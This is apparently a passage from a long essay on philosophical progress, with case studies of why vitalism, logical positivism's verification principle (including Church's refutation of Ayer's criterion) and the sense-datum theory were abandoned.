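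Ross thinks this distrust is less common, and less justified, than people suggest. Members of a research programme share methods and assumptions, so they can reasonably rely on one another. For example, a theorist who studies voting rules can trust another's proof from axioms they both accept. Ross argues that such a group could even know the answer to a big question while the rest of the field disagrees, provided the group's methods are reliable and its answer is true.

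Members of different programmes have good reason not to trust each other's answers, though, because you can't believe both experts when they contradict each other. Since disagreement causes some of the distrust, distrust can't be the whole cause of disagreement. If four programmes of equal size give incompatible answers, at most a quarter of their members can be right. Ross accepts that most philosophers are probably working for the wrong programme, but says their work may still help their successors.

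### Giving up a view without a replacement

Suppose that everyone gives up a false theory and nobody can agree on what should replace it. The four accounts give different verdicts.

On the truthlikeness account, whether abandoning a false theory counts as progress depends on what people believe instead. Suppose the old theory has a truthlikeness of 0.5, and its supporters spread evenly over three rivals with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average is still 0.5, so they have made no progress, even though they have all stopped believing something false. If they adopt no new theory and believe only that the old one is wrong, they might even go backwards, because that belief is true but contains very little information.

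The problem-solving account is less strict, because it counts giving up the theory as progress if this removes a problem that the theory created. But it also means that a tradition can make progress by its own standards when its members get bored with a problem and decide that it is unimportant.

On the understanding account, whether the failure counts as progress depends on what people learn from it. If they discover that meaning depends on more than behaviour, they understand meaning better, just as someone understands a crash better after ruling out the car's colour as a cause. Dellsén and colleagues suggest a version of this account in which publishing the right information is enough, so a good objection could count as progress before it persuaded anyone.

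The knowledge account fits this case well, even though it is the account that disagreement threatens most. Philosophers who disagree about what should replace a theory may still all agree that the theory is false, so no dispute on that point undermines their knowledge. They do need good reasons for rejecting it. If they merely followed a fashion, they don't know that the theory is false, even if it is.

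Stoljar would count such a rejection as solving any problem that depended on the theory. Dellsén and colleagues think he can be right about this even if his critics are also right that a positive answer would often have been worth more. Helton can also allow for such a rejection, since a community that has ruled out one answer to a core question can still disagree about the rest. But if philosophers used their present methods to learn that even one important theory was false, the strongest form of philosophical primitivism is mistaken.

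Dietrich would not count the rejection of a theory as enough, because he wants a true theory that most philosophers accept. He could add that the rejection may not last, since Gibbard defended contingent identity only five years after Kripke attacked it. To answer him, a historian would need a view that philosophers abandoned and have not revived because the objections to it still hold.

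## Why was vitalism given up?

Vitalism is a good candidate for a view that people abandoned for lasting reasons. Biologists now know in some detail how living things do what vitalists thought no ordinary matter could do, and very few of them want to revive the theory. A leading embryologist was still defending vitalism in the late 1920s, so the popular story that it ended in 1828, when a chemist disproved it by making urea in a laboratory, is wrong.

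### Three claims under one name

Most of the older vitalists believed in a special force or substance. *What was really wrong (and right) with vitalism?* (Boucher, 2026) describes a family of theories on which living matter contains something immaterial, such as a vital fluid, spark or force. These theories flourished in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The physiologist J. S. Haldane later wrote that vitalism was the usual belief among scientists until about 1850, including physicists and chemists who had studied living things closely. Historians have to rely on recollections like this one. Some chemists held a narrower version, that only a living body could make the compounds found in plants and animals.

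Other vitalists believed in a principle that steers a living thing towards a goal, such as the complete form of an adult animal. The German embryologist Hans Driesch and the French philosopher Henri Bergson defended such views in the early twentieth century. By then most biologists had turned against vitalism, but in Italy it was the strongest approach to the study of organic form, according to *Organic form and evolution*.

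The weakest claim is that biology needs principles of its own that do not follow from physics and chemistry. This requires no immaterial ingredient. The organicists, a group of early twentieth-century biologists and philosophers, thought the missing principle was organisation, the way the parts of an organism depend on one another and on the whole. One of them, Ludwig von Bertalanffy, wanted to get beyond both vitalism and mechanism, but credited Driesch with bringing the concept of wholeness into science, as *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* reports. Organicism has recently been revived, so when people say vitalism is dead, they can only mean the claims about an extra force or a guiding principle.

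### Half an egg, a whole larva

The most impressive evidence for vitalism came from laboratory experiments. August Weismann, a German biologist, had proposed that the nucleus of an egg contains a complicated structure, which cell division gradually takes apart. The first division might separate the material for the animal's right side from that for its left, and later divisions would continue until each cell had only the piece that determined what it would become. This was a mechanistic theory, and in 1888 Wilhelm Roux seemed to confirm it. He killed one of the first two cells of a frog's egg with a hot needle, and the surviving cell grew into half an embryo.

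In 1891 Driesch set out to confirm Roux's result with sea urchins. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos into a small glass tube of sea water and shook it hard for about five minutes. Each batch yielded only about ten separated cells. After several rounds he had about fifty, and thirty survived the first few divisions.

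At first these cells divided as if their missing partners were still attached, and by the first evening they had formed hemispheres of about two hundred cells. Driesch was convinced he would get half-larvae. Instead, the edges bent inwards, and by morning the hemispheres had closed into small spheres, which grew into complete but undersized larvae. He describes this in the Gifford Archives' *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, which comes from lectures he first gave in Aberdeen in 1907.

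He then showed that one of the first four cells could also produce a whole larva, and so could three of the four together. In 1893 he squeezed embryos between glass plates so that the first eight cells lay in one flat sheet instead of two layers of four, and they developed into normal larvae. Oxford University Press' *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification* explains that the animals should have been deformed if each nucleus held the instructions for one part of the body.

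Roux's half-embryos turned out to depend on how he had treated the eggs. Thomas Hunt Morgan also killed one of the two frog cells and found that the surviving cell could produce a half or a whole embryo, depending on whether he turned the egg over. In 1910 Jesse McClendon repeated Driesch's result with frogs.

### The argument against machines

Driesch had refuted one mechanistic theory. By 1899 he had concluded that no mechanistic theory could be right, and he set out the reasoning with a formula. The fate of a part X of the embryo, which he called its prospective value, depends on three things:

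p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the embryo or fragment, l is the position of X within it, and E is whatever stays the same in every case, including the normal proportions of the animal. Driesch wanted to know what E was.

Driesch ruled out external causes, because nothing outside the embryo determines where each part goes. He also ruled out a chemical compound that breaks down in stages, partly because a skeleton has bones of many shapes made from one material. That left a machine, by which he meant any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical effect. Any large enough piece of the early embryo can form a whole animal, so every such piece would have to contain the complete machine. But the pieces overlap, and a cell at the edge of one is in the middle of another, so each cell would have to be able to serve as every part of the machine. Driesch thought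 this was absurd and concluded that E was a basic factor in nature, not an arrangement of matter. He named it entelechy, borrowing Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself.

Driesch's argument by elimination failed because his list of possibilities was incomplete. He mocked the idea of a machine that is the same in all its parts, but an animal's body is rather like that. Nearly every cell contains a full copy of the animal's genes, and the genes it uses depend partly on signals from its neighbours. If half the cells are missing, the signals change and the remaining cells take on different roles. Driesch came close to this idea when he compared the embryo to a hundred workmen building a bridge, some of whom fall ill while the rest finish the job. The workmen could do this without a guiding spirit if each of them had the whole plan and could see who was missing.

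Nobody knew those details when the physicist and philosopher Philipp Frank criticised Driesch in 1932. But he could still point out that Driesch had not considered every possible mechanism or shown that nobody would find one later.

### The urea legend

The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Vital Force* still credits a single 1828 experiment with destroying vitalism. Friedrich Wöhler combined cyanic acid with ammonia, which in theory should have produced a salt, ammonium cyanate. Instead he got urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals, and he wrote excitedly to his former teacher Jacob Berzelius that he could make it without a kidney.

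*The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (Ramberg, 2000) compares the legend with what chemists said at the time. Wöhler wanted to know whether two different substances could contain the same elements in the same proportions, and urea and ammonium cyanate were an excellent example. His paper does not mention the vital force, although Ramberg thinks he probably had it in mind. Berzelius replied with jokes about urine and remarked that it was odd for a salt to stop behaving like one. Nine years later, Berzelius published a textbook whose 26-page introduction to organic chemistry defended a vital force and did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound.

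Wöhler himself saw a gap in the evidence. Chemists made his starting materials from things that had once been alive, so a vitalist could say that the materials still contained the organic element.

The dramatic version came later. In the 1840s the historian Hermann Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic compounds. Hermann Kolbe, who had studied under Wöhler, put a longer version in a textbook in 1854. By 1931 Bernard Jaffe's popular history had portrayed Wöhler as a crusader who tried repeatedly to refute the vital force. Ramberg found the synthesis in 30 of 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996, with claims about its effect on vitalism that ranged from none to fatal. A person or a model that learned the history from the inaccurate textbooks would get a false idea of how scientists change their minds.

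The synthesis did have some effect. Anyone who thought that only living bodies could make organic compounds eventually had to give up that view, as Kolbe made acetic acid from inorganic materials in the 1840s and Marcelin Berthelot and others made many more compounds. But Ramberg suspects that when chemists described how organic and inorganic chemistry were united, they exaggerated how separate the two had been. The historian Timothy Lipman also pointed out in the 1960s that chemists of Wöhler's day distinguished organic substances from organised bodies, such as plants and animals, so a vitalist could accept that a chemist had made urea and still deny that chemistry could explain living things.

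### Fermentation without cells

Eduard Buchner's 1897 experiment gave more direct evidence against vitalism. Chemists already knew about several enzymes, which are substances that speed up reactions in living things, but they had repeatedly failed to extract one that turned sugar into alcohol. Only living yeast seemed able to do that. *Looking Back*, a short history of enzymes, reports that vitalists took this failure as evidence that enzymes could do simple jobs, such as splitting a molecule with water, but that more complex reactions needed a life force.

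Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that the juice fermented sugar with no living cells in it. He thought a single enzyme was responsible, but *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes* explains that there are many and that biochemists spent decades purifying them. His mistake did not help the vitalists' case, because the enzymes work outside the cell however many there are.

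Buchner could refute the vitalists cleanly because they had made a specific claim, that fermentation was impossible without life. They could still reply that only living yeast makes the enzymes, or move on to some process nobody had explained yet. Driesch was still defending vitalism in his Aberdeen lectures ten years after Buchner's discovery. His case rested on how embryos develop, so fermentation had no bearing on it.

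### A force without laws

Driesch defended entelechy by comparing it to magnetism. Physicists explain things with invisible forces, he said, and he wanted to do the same. Rudolf Carnap, a logical positivist in the Vienna Circle, replied that physicists had also supplied laws. For example, if you hang a magnetised needle by its middle, one end will point north. Driesch had no comparable law about entelechy.

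*Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism* (Chen, 2019) shows that Carnap and his allies thought the dispute over whether everything is ultimately matter was empty. Unlike many philosophers now, they did not object to entelechy because it was immaterial. Carl Hempel noted that nobody can see a field in physics any more than an entelechy, but physicists have laws for how a field affects bodies. Frank was willing to let people say that heavy objects strive towards the centre of the earth, because we can use mechanics to work out exactly how they move. He wanted Driesch to provide a rule for how much one can remove from a dividing egg before it fails to form a whole animal.

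Driesch might have answered that his formula does make predictions, but those predictions don't depend on there being an entelechy. He applied the formula to *Tubularia*, a small relative of the sea anemone that can regrow its head from a piece of stem. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a ring of tentacles always forms a fifth of the way along the piece. The ring would then appear 2 mm along a 10 mm piece and 1 mm along a 5 mm piece. Adding that an entelechy maintains this proportion changes neither number, and it doesn't let us predict how short a piece can be and still regrow a head.

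This objection shows that entelechy explains nothing, not that it doesn't exist. Hempel went further and said that the concept had no empirical meaning, but the objection doesn't depend on his theory of meaning. T. H. Huxley had already made a similar complaint about vital forces, and his grandson Julian had mocked Bergson's *élan vital* by suggesting an *élan locomotif* to explain railway engines, a joke recounted in *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe*.

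Boucher argues instead that if we have no clear idea of what makes something physical, we also have no clear idea of what an immaterial force would be, so vitalists who posited one were not saying anything definite. Boucher suggests reading them more charitably, as predicting that ordinary science would never explain life. This reading doesn't fit Driesch very well, since he thought of entelechy as a positive discovery. But it fits the many vitalists who used the vital force as a label for whatever they could not explain, and their prediction was reasonable when so little was known about the chemistry of cells.

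### Experiment or argument?

The prediction failed, but much of the evidence came after most biologists had stopped believing it. In the 1930s even Frank agreed with Driesch that mechanistic explanations were unavailable in most areas of biology. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists worked out the genetic code in the 1960s. So molecular biology cannot be what first turned most biologists against vitalism, though it helps explain why they haven't gone back to it.

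The earlier biologists had a track record. Chemists had made organic compounds, Buchner had fermented sugar without cells, and after 1900 geneticists were tracing heredity to chromosomes. Vitalists had little comparable success. The philosopher David Hull, whom Boucher quotes, says that their theory led to no advances in research. It was sensible to bet that mechanists would one day explain embryos too, but it was still a bet, and Driesch was not unreasonable to refuse it in 1907.

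Vitalism seems to have been given up mainly because of experiments, although no single experiment was decisive and the best-known one had very little effect. Experimenters proved vitalists wrong about particular processes and built the theories that eventually explained the rest. The philosophers' argument had a smaller role. A principle that predicts nothing is compatible with any experimental result, and Frank and Carnap explained why this was a weakness.

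Biologists would probably still have dropped entelechy once they could explain development without it, even if philosophers had never written about it. If the experiments had gone differently, those philosophers could still have called entelechy an empty explanation, but vitalists could reasonably have kept saying that something was missing. Turnover in the field may have sped up vitalism's decline, but without surveys nobody can say by how much.

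This partly answers Dietrich, who doubts that victories in philosophy last. The rejection of vitalism has lasted because the explanations that replaced it still work. He could fairly reply that biologists and chemists deserve most of the credit.

### Is the problem of consciousness like the problem of life?

Some philosophers hope that the problem of consciousness will disappear, as the need for a vital force did. Chalmers distinguishes the "easy" problems of how a brain performs functions, such as telling things apart and reporting on its own states, from the "hard" problem of why performing those functions comes with any experience at all. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett invents a vitalist who argues the same way about life. The vitalist grants that biologists may explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but says they will have left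 out life itself, because we can imagine something that does all of this without being alive. Dennett replies that we can't really imagine it, since being alive is nothing more than such processes. He thinks Chalmers has made the same mistake, and that there is nothing to explain about consciousness beyond what it does.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers replies that Dennett had to invent his vitalist because real vitalists didn't argue that way. They asked how a merely physical system could perform such complicated functions, and biologists answered by showing how. He thinks we could know how the brain performs every function and still not know why there is experience. He also says experience is one of the facts that need explaining, not something he posits to explain other facts, as vitalists posited the vital force.

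Driesch's case supports Chalmers on the history. He argued entirely from performance, saying that an embryo can rebuild itself from a fragment and that no machine could do the same. He did not say that a machine might do it and still not be alive. Other vitalists may have been closer to the vitalist Dennett invented. *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?* (2010) defines vitalism as the belief that no amount of physical detail could ever explain why living things are alive. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, argues that the analogy has merit and should make us sceptical of Chalmers's argument. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, observes that many people find the comparison encouraging but seldom spell it out.

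The comparison is most useful against the argument that no physical system could recognise a face or describe its own thoughts because we can't see how it would work. Driesch was in a similar position, since he was a careful experimenter who went through every mechanism he could think of and still missed the right one. Chalmers, by contrast, expects science to explain those abilities but claims that the explanation will leave experience out. The history of vitalism would count against him only if experience, like life, is entirely a matter of what a system does, and he and Dennett disagree about whether it is.

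## Why was logical positivism given up?

When Hempel said that "entelechy" had no empirical meaning, he was applying a general test for whether a sentence is meaningful. The logical positivists hoped this test would end many of the oldest disputes in philosophy by showing that neither side was claiming anything. But they never found a version that counted all of science as meaningful and excluded metaphysics, and they and their friends discovered most of the problems themselves.

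### The programme

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers and scientists who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick from 1924 to 1936. Its members included Carnap, Frank, the social scientist Otto Neurath and the mathematician Hans Hahn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), they shared the view that every statement is either analytic or synthetic. Analytic statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true by logic or meaning alone, and the Circle counted all of mathematics among them. All other statements are synthetic and are subject to the verification principle, which requires that observation could bear on their truth.

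Kant had believed in a further class of truths, which are about the world but which we can know without observation, and he counted Euclid's geometry among them. The Circle replied that Einstein's theory of relativity had shown Euclid's geometry to be false of physical space.

A. J. Ayer, a young British philosopher, attended the Circle's meetings in early 1933 and popularised its ideas in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, quotes one of his examples of nonsense, the sentence that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Some philosophers called reality as a single whole the Absolute. Ayer complained that no possible observation would help anyone decide whether the sentence is true. He counted observations that people could not yet make. In 1936 nobody could check whether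 there were mountains on the far side of the moon, but people knew what it would take to find out.

The positivists wanted to exclude much more than talk of the Absolute. In his introduction to the anthology *Logical Positivism* (1959), Ayer mentions the disputes over whether the world is one thing or many and whether the things we perceive exist outside anyone's mind. The rival answers are consistent with everything we could ever observe, so the Circle dismissed the questions. Hume had also wanted to throw out metaphysics, and Kant had argued that it was beyond human understanding. The positivists' new idea was that metaphysical claims had no meaning to understand. Ayer similarly treated moral judgements as expressions of emotion that are neither true nor false.

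It is hard to say how many philosophers accepted all this. The movement held international congresses throughout the 1930s and had allies in Berlin, Warsaw, Scandinavia, Britain and the United States. In 1959 Ayer described positivism as dominant in England and Scandinavia, but he was counting every kind of analytic and strongly empirical philosophy. The strict doctrine had fewer supporters. Most German-speaking philosophers ignored the Circle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* quotes a 1935 letter in which Ayer complained that his views had cost him money at Oxford, where metaphysics still predominated. Yet Russell (1947), in *Review of Language, Truth and Logic, 2nd ed*, wrote that he would have liked to write Ayer's book himself when young. Leading philosophers in several countries defended the doctrine, but it may never have had the support of a majority.

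### Too strict, then too loose

To make the verification principle precise, a positivist has to define an observation sentence and then say how a meaningful sentence must relate to observation sentences. Hempel's *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950) reviews the attempts. For Hempel, an observation sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower is taller than the buildings near it", says that a particular thing has or lacks some property that a person could directly observe. Positivists disagreed about the details of this definition, but the relation was harder to describe.

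Under the simplest version of the verification principle, a sentence is meaningful only if some finite set of observation sentences would prove it true. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom the Circle admired but who never joined it, proposed this strict requirement in conversation with Schlick in December 1929. It rules out scientific laws. However many pieces of copper expand when heated, the next one might not, so no finite set of observations proves that copper always expands. Schlick accepted this consequence and said that laws are instructions for forming statements, not statements themselves. Carnap and several others found this unacceptable, and by about 1931 they had turned against the requirement.

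Hempel adds a logical difficulty. One observation could prove the sentence "there is a black swan", so it passes the test. Its denial, "no swan is black", is a claim about every swan, so it fails. But if a sentence can be true or false, its denial should be too.

Another answer is that a sentence is meaningful if observation could prove it false. This admits laws, because one piece of copper that shrank when heated would refute the law that copper expands when heated. But it excludes bare claims that something exists. In Ayer's example, it would be meaningless to say that abominable snowmen exist, because no failed search could prove that there are none, yet meaningful to deny it, because finding one would refute the denial. Karl Popper had proposed falsifiability in 1934, but as a way to tell science from other subjects, not as a test of meaning.

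Accepting sentences that pass either test doesn't solve the problem. Take "every substance has a solvent". To prove it, we would have to examine every substance. To refute it, we would have to show that some substance has no solvent, which would mean trying every possible one. The University of Notre Dame notes add that sentences like "most ravens are black" and any claim about electrons, which nobody observes directly, also fail both tests.

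In 1936 Ayer therefore proposed a much weaker test, which required only that some possible observation be relevant to whether the sentence is true. More exactly, a sentence passes if, combined with other premises, it implies an observation sentence that those premises don't imply alone. This works well for sentences about electrons. "Electrons are flowing through this wire", combined with the premise "if electrons are flowing through this wire, the needle will move", implies that the needle will move, and the premise doesn't imply this by itself.

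But any sentence can pass this test in the same way. From "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red", it follows that the apple is red, and again the second premise doesn't imply this by itself. The argument works just as well with any other sentence in place of "the Absolute is lazy". The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed this out, and Ayer admitted it in the second edition of his book. Because the two arguments have the same form, Ayer had to restrict the extra premises in a way that allowed the one about electrons but excluded the one about the apple.

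### Church's proof

Under Ayer's repair, published in 1946, a sentence that is not analytic is meaningful only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if together with one or more observation sentences it entails an observation sentence that they do not entail alone. A sentence is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable sentence that those premises do not entail alone. Each of those premises must itself be analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

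This answers the apple example, because anyone who wants to use "if the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red" as a premise must first show that it is verifiable, without assuming that the sentence about the Absolute is verifiable.

The American logician Alonzo Church refuted the repair in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ayer gives the proof. Take any three observation sentences, O1, O2 and O3, none of which entails another, and any sentence S whatever. Then form the compound sentence

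M = (not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S).

For example, let O1 be "the cup is white", O2 "the bell is ringing", O3 "the window is open" and S "the Absolute is lazy". Then M is the statement that either the cup is not white and the bell is ringing, or the window is open and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. Suppose that M and O1 are true. The cup is white, so the first half of M is false and the second half must be true, which means that the window is open. So M and O1 together entail O3. O1 alone does not, so M is directly verifiable and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
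2. Now suppose that M and S are true. The Absolute is lazy, so the second half of M is false and the first half must be true, which means that the bell is ringing. So M and S together entail O2. If M alone does not entail O2, then S is indirectly verifiable.
3. If M alone does entail O2, then so does each half of M, because either half is enough to make M true. In particular, O3 and not-S together entail O2. O3 alone does not, so not-S is directly verifiable.

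Either way, S or its negation passes. The cases where only the negation passes don't help Ayer. The third step is needed only if S follows from "O3 and not-O2", for example if S is "the bell is not ringing", and such a sentence has something to do with observation. The sentences Ayer wanted to exclude have nothing to do with observation, and they all pass at the second step.

Ayer might reply that nonsense can't be part of a meaningful sentence. If S is nonsense, then M is nonsense too, and nothing follows from it. Hempel accepted a similar reply to two of his own objections to the stricter tests, after students in his graduate seminar pointed it out. But it is hard to see how this reply could save Ayer's test, because applying the test means working out what follows from a sentence. If we first had to know whether the sentence was nonsense, we wouldn't need the test.

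Church's proof is a very clear example of philosophical correction. Ayer's definition was precise and had a stated purpose, and anyone can check that it fails, which also makes it a possible test for AI models. Ayer supplied the premises himself, so he could hardly dismiss the proof by denying one, as Coliva and Doulas observe philosophers can do with most objections. The proof refutes only this definition and leaves open whether a better one exists.

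### Does the principle pass its own test?

The Circle's opponents had a quicker objection, that the verification principle is meaningless by its own standard, since it does not seem to be true by logic or meaning alone and no observation seems to bear on it. We could treat it as a hypothesis about how people use the word "meaningful", but then it is false, since people often call metaphysical sentences meaningful.

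Wittgenstein had accepted a similar charge against his own *Tractatus*, the 1921 book that had so impressed the Circle. He told readers to treat its sentences as a ladder to throw away after climbing it. Ayer thought this was inconsistent, because a nonsensical principle states nothing and so can't state a truth.

Carnap had a better reply. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), he considers several versions of the requirement, each restricting the language of science in a different way. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, quotes him as preferring to put the principle forward as "a proposal or requirement" rather than an assertion. A proposal is neither true nor false, so it doesn't have to pass a test meant for sentences that are true or false. Hempel took the same line, but insisted that the proposal was not arbitrary. He thought it should agree with our judgements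 in clear cases, so a version that makes ordinary scientific laws meaningless is a bad one. It should also help us build a consistent theory of knowledge.

This reply removes the contradiction, but people can decline a proposal. Ayer conceded in 1959 that metaphysical statements may differ from scientific ones, but that it does not follow that they are meaningless "unless one makes it follow". The Circle had promised to show that the old disputes were empty. If the principle is a proposal, a positivist can only give reasons for dropping those disputes, and a metaphysician may have reasons for continuing them.

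Berlin also objected that we have to understand a sentence before we can work out how to verify it, so the method of verification can't be what gives the sentence its meaning. Uebel points out that the Circle held two views about how verification relates to meaning. Wittgenstein and Schlick thought that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it, and Berlin's objection applies most obviously to them. Carnap, at least from 1935, wanted only a test of whether a sentence has a meaning, and could leave another theory to explain what the meaning is.

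### How Carnap and Hempel retreated

Carnap also tried to build the test into the vocabulary of science. In 1932 he required that every scientific term be reducible to terms for things we can observe. If every word is connected to observation, it is impossible to form a sentence about the Absolute.

Many ordinary scientific words are hard to define this way. Hempel uses temperature as an example. Suppose we define "this cup is at 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer touches this cup, it reads 20". In the logic that the positivists used, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. So if no thermometer is touching the cup, definitions of this form make it true that the cup is at 20 degrees and also that it is at 90. We mean that a thermometer *would* read 20 if it touched the cup, but nobody had a satisfactory theory of sentences about what would happen.

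Carnap responded to this problem in 1936–37 by no longer requiring full definitions. He suggested rules such as "if a thermometer is touching the cup, then the cup is at 20 degrees if and only if the thermometer reads 20". This rule doesn't cover a cup that no thermometer is touching, so it gives only part of the meaning of "temperature", and rules for other instruments can add more. By 1939 he had accepted that such rules were not enough for the most theoretical terms in physics. An electric field can have any of infinitely many mathematical forms, and we can describe what we would observe only for the simplest ones.

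In a 1950 paper, Hempel traced these changes and concluded that it was useless to keep looking for a test of whether a single sentence is meaningful based on its logical relation to observation sentences. The results so far suggested that any such test would admit too many sentences, exclude too many, or both. He proposed instead that a sentence is meaningful if we can translate it into a suitably restricted language. By 1959 he had lost confidence in this idea too, because he could not say clearly what counted as a translation.

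In a note added to the reprint that year, Hempel wrote that meaningfulness belongs to whole systems of sentences, such as scientific theories, and that the idea of a sharp line between the meaningful and the meaningless "has lost its promise". He recommended comparing systems by how simple they are, how much they explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them. A critic who takes this approach can still object that Driesch's entelechy predicts nothing, without having to call it meaningless.

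Hempel concluded that a sharp test of meaningfulness was impossible because about twenty years of attempts had failed, but he had no proof. Biologists gave up on vitalism for a similar reason. Still, Hempel had shared the positivists' aims and had nothing obvious to gain from the conclusion, so his change of mind is better evidence than a rival's criticism would be.

### Quine and the analytic/synthetic distinction

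Quine made the most famous attack in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he argued that philosophers had no good account of the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. They say that "all bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" means the same as "unmarried man". But when they try to explain sameness of meaning, they rely on notions such as necessity, which they can explain only by using analyticity.

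He also argued that we never test a sentence by itself. When a prediction fails, we can blame any of the assumptions behind it, and in an extreme case we could even change our logic. If so, no sharp line separates the sentences that observation might lead us to give up from those that are safe from it.

This was a serious threat because the positivists needed analytic truths to explain how we can know mathematics, which doesn't seem to depend on observation. Without analytic truths, empiricists would need another explanation.

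But some positivists had already accepted the point about testing. Ayer accepted in 1936 that we test a theory as a whole, and Hempel gave an example in a paper published a year before Quine's. The hypothesis that the tuberculosis germ is rod-shaped implies that we will see rods under a microscope only if we also assume a theory of how the microscope works. Quine also kept part of the positivists' view. As Uebel notes, he was later happy to say that he held a verification theory of meaning.

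Philosophers often credit Quine's paper with ending the movement, but most now disagree with its best-known conclusion, the rejection of the analytic/synthetic distinction. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 65% of respondents accepted the distinction and 27% rejected it. In 2020, 64% of respondents in comparable departments accepted it, 21% rejected it, and 16% gave another answer. Among the larger group surveyed that year, 62.5% accepted it and 25.8% rejected it.

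Quine's argument may have had an effect that these figures miss. Nobody surveyed philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s, so support for the distinction may have collapsed and then recovered. Hempel, for one, wrote in 1959 that the distinction had lost its promise along with the idea of meaningfulness. A philosopher today can also accept that "all bachelors are unmarried" is analytic and still doubt that all of mathematics is true in the same way. Even so, the dates and the figures make it unlikely that the main problem with the verification principle was the one Quine raised. Church's proof and Hempel's first survey appeared before Quine's attack, and neither depends on rejecting the distinction. Someone who accepts the distinction still has no precise version of the principle that does what Ayer wanted.

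### What survived

The ban on metaphysics failed. In the 2020 survey, metaphysics was the second most common specialism, after epistemology, the study of knowledge. By 1973 even Ayer allowed that a metaphysical theory might be a useful way of arranging the facts, provided it explained something. He still thought meaning and evidence were closely connected, and that a precise principle linking them would first require a good theory of how evidence supports a claim.

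Other parts of the programme still have defenders. Ayer's theory of ethics is a version of non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements do not state facts, which 21% of respondents favoured in 2020. When asked which dead philosophers they identified with, 80 of the 1,785 respondents chose Carnap, as many as chose Russell and more than chose Plato. Some philosophers are working on the criterion again. Uebel reports that in 2014 James Justus revived Carnap's last version, from 1956, and that in 2017 Sebastian Lutz derived another from Carnap's work. Both depend on carefully constructed languages, so even if they succeed, they will not give us a quick way to dismiss a sentence of ordinary English.

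Historians have also found that a weaker version of the verification principle came before the strict one. In 1928 Carnap published a version that required only that we can conceive of an experience that would support the sentence or its denial. The strict version came from Wittgenstein more than a year later, and Carnap seems to have adopted it briefly before going back to something like his earlier view. This corrects the usual story, in which the positivists began with a simple, strict principle and weakened it whenever someone found a counterexample. The group's move to the strict version was a mistake, made partly out of admiration for Wittgenstein, and some members reversed it within about two years.

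Critics have also treated Ayer's book as a statement of the whole Circle's views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Circle, nearly all of the doctrines that later critics attacked already had opponents inside the group. The Circle broke up in the 1930s mainly because its members died or fled abroad, but their arguments about the principle continued for another twenty years.

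In 1991 Hempel said people were wrong to dismiss the Circle's ideas as out of date, because they were forgetting Neurath. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. He wanted to study science partly by empirical methods, and he never looked for foundations that were certain. Hempel thought none of the fundamental objections to logical positivism affected this approach. The entry disagrees with him about exactly where to draw the line between Neurath and the others, but he was right that Church's proof doesn't affect someone who never relied on a formal test for single sentences.

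## Why was the sense-datum theory given up?

Neurath thought science could do without foundations that were certain, but many English-speaking philosophers of his time thought perception provided them. According to the sense-datum theory, when you seem to see a tomato, you are directly aware of a red patch, even if you are hallucinating. You could be wrong about the tomato, but it seems much harder to be wrong about the patch. The theory has lost nearly all its support, though no critic refuted it as cleanly as Church refuted Ayer.

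### What the theorists believed

G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, made the term "sense-data" prominent in a December 1909 lecture. His examples included the colours he saw, the sounds he heard and the pain of a toothache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), he thought it obvious that such things exist and asked only whether they are mental. He concluded that they are not, because he distinguished awareness of blue from the blue itself.

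Russell's main example in *The Problems of Philosophy* was a table. As you walk around it, the shape you see changes. The real table doesn't change shape, so he concluded that it is not what you immediately see. In 1912 he thought the table causes your sense-data. By 1914 he had stopped inferring a table as their cause, and treated physical objects as constructions out of sense-data and similar items that nobody is sensing.

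H. H. Price, who had studied with Moore, published an especially thorough defence of the theory in 1932. He argued that someone looking at a tomato can doubt whether anything physical is there, but can't doubt that a red, bulgy patch exists. In 1940 Ayer argued, in keeping with his positivism, that the theory's supporters and opponents were really choosing between ways of talking. They agreed about how a tilted penny looks, so he thought no observation could decide between them. He recommended talking about sense-data.

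Moore, Russell and Price mostly agreed that we are directly aware of sense-data, that only one person can be aware of each, and that they have the properties they appear to have. These philosophers usually thought of sense-data as neither mental nor physical. Only later did philosophers begin to treat sense-data as mind-dependent.

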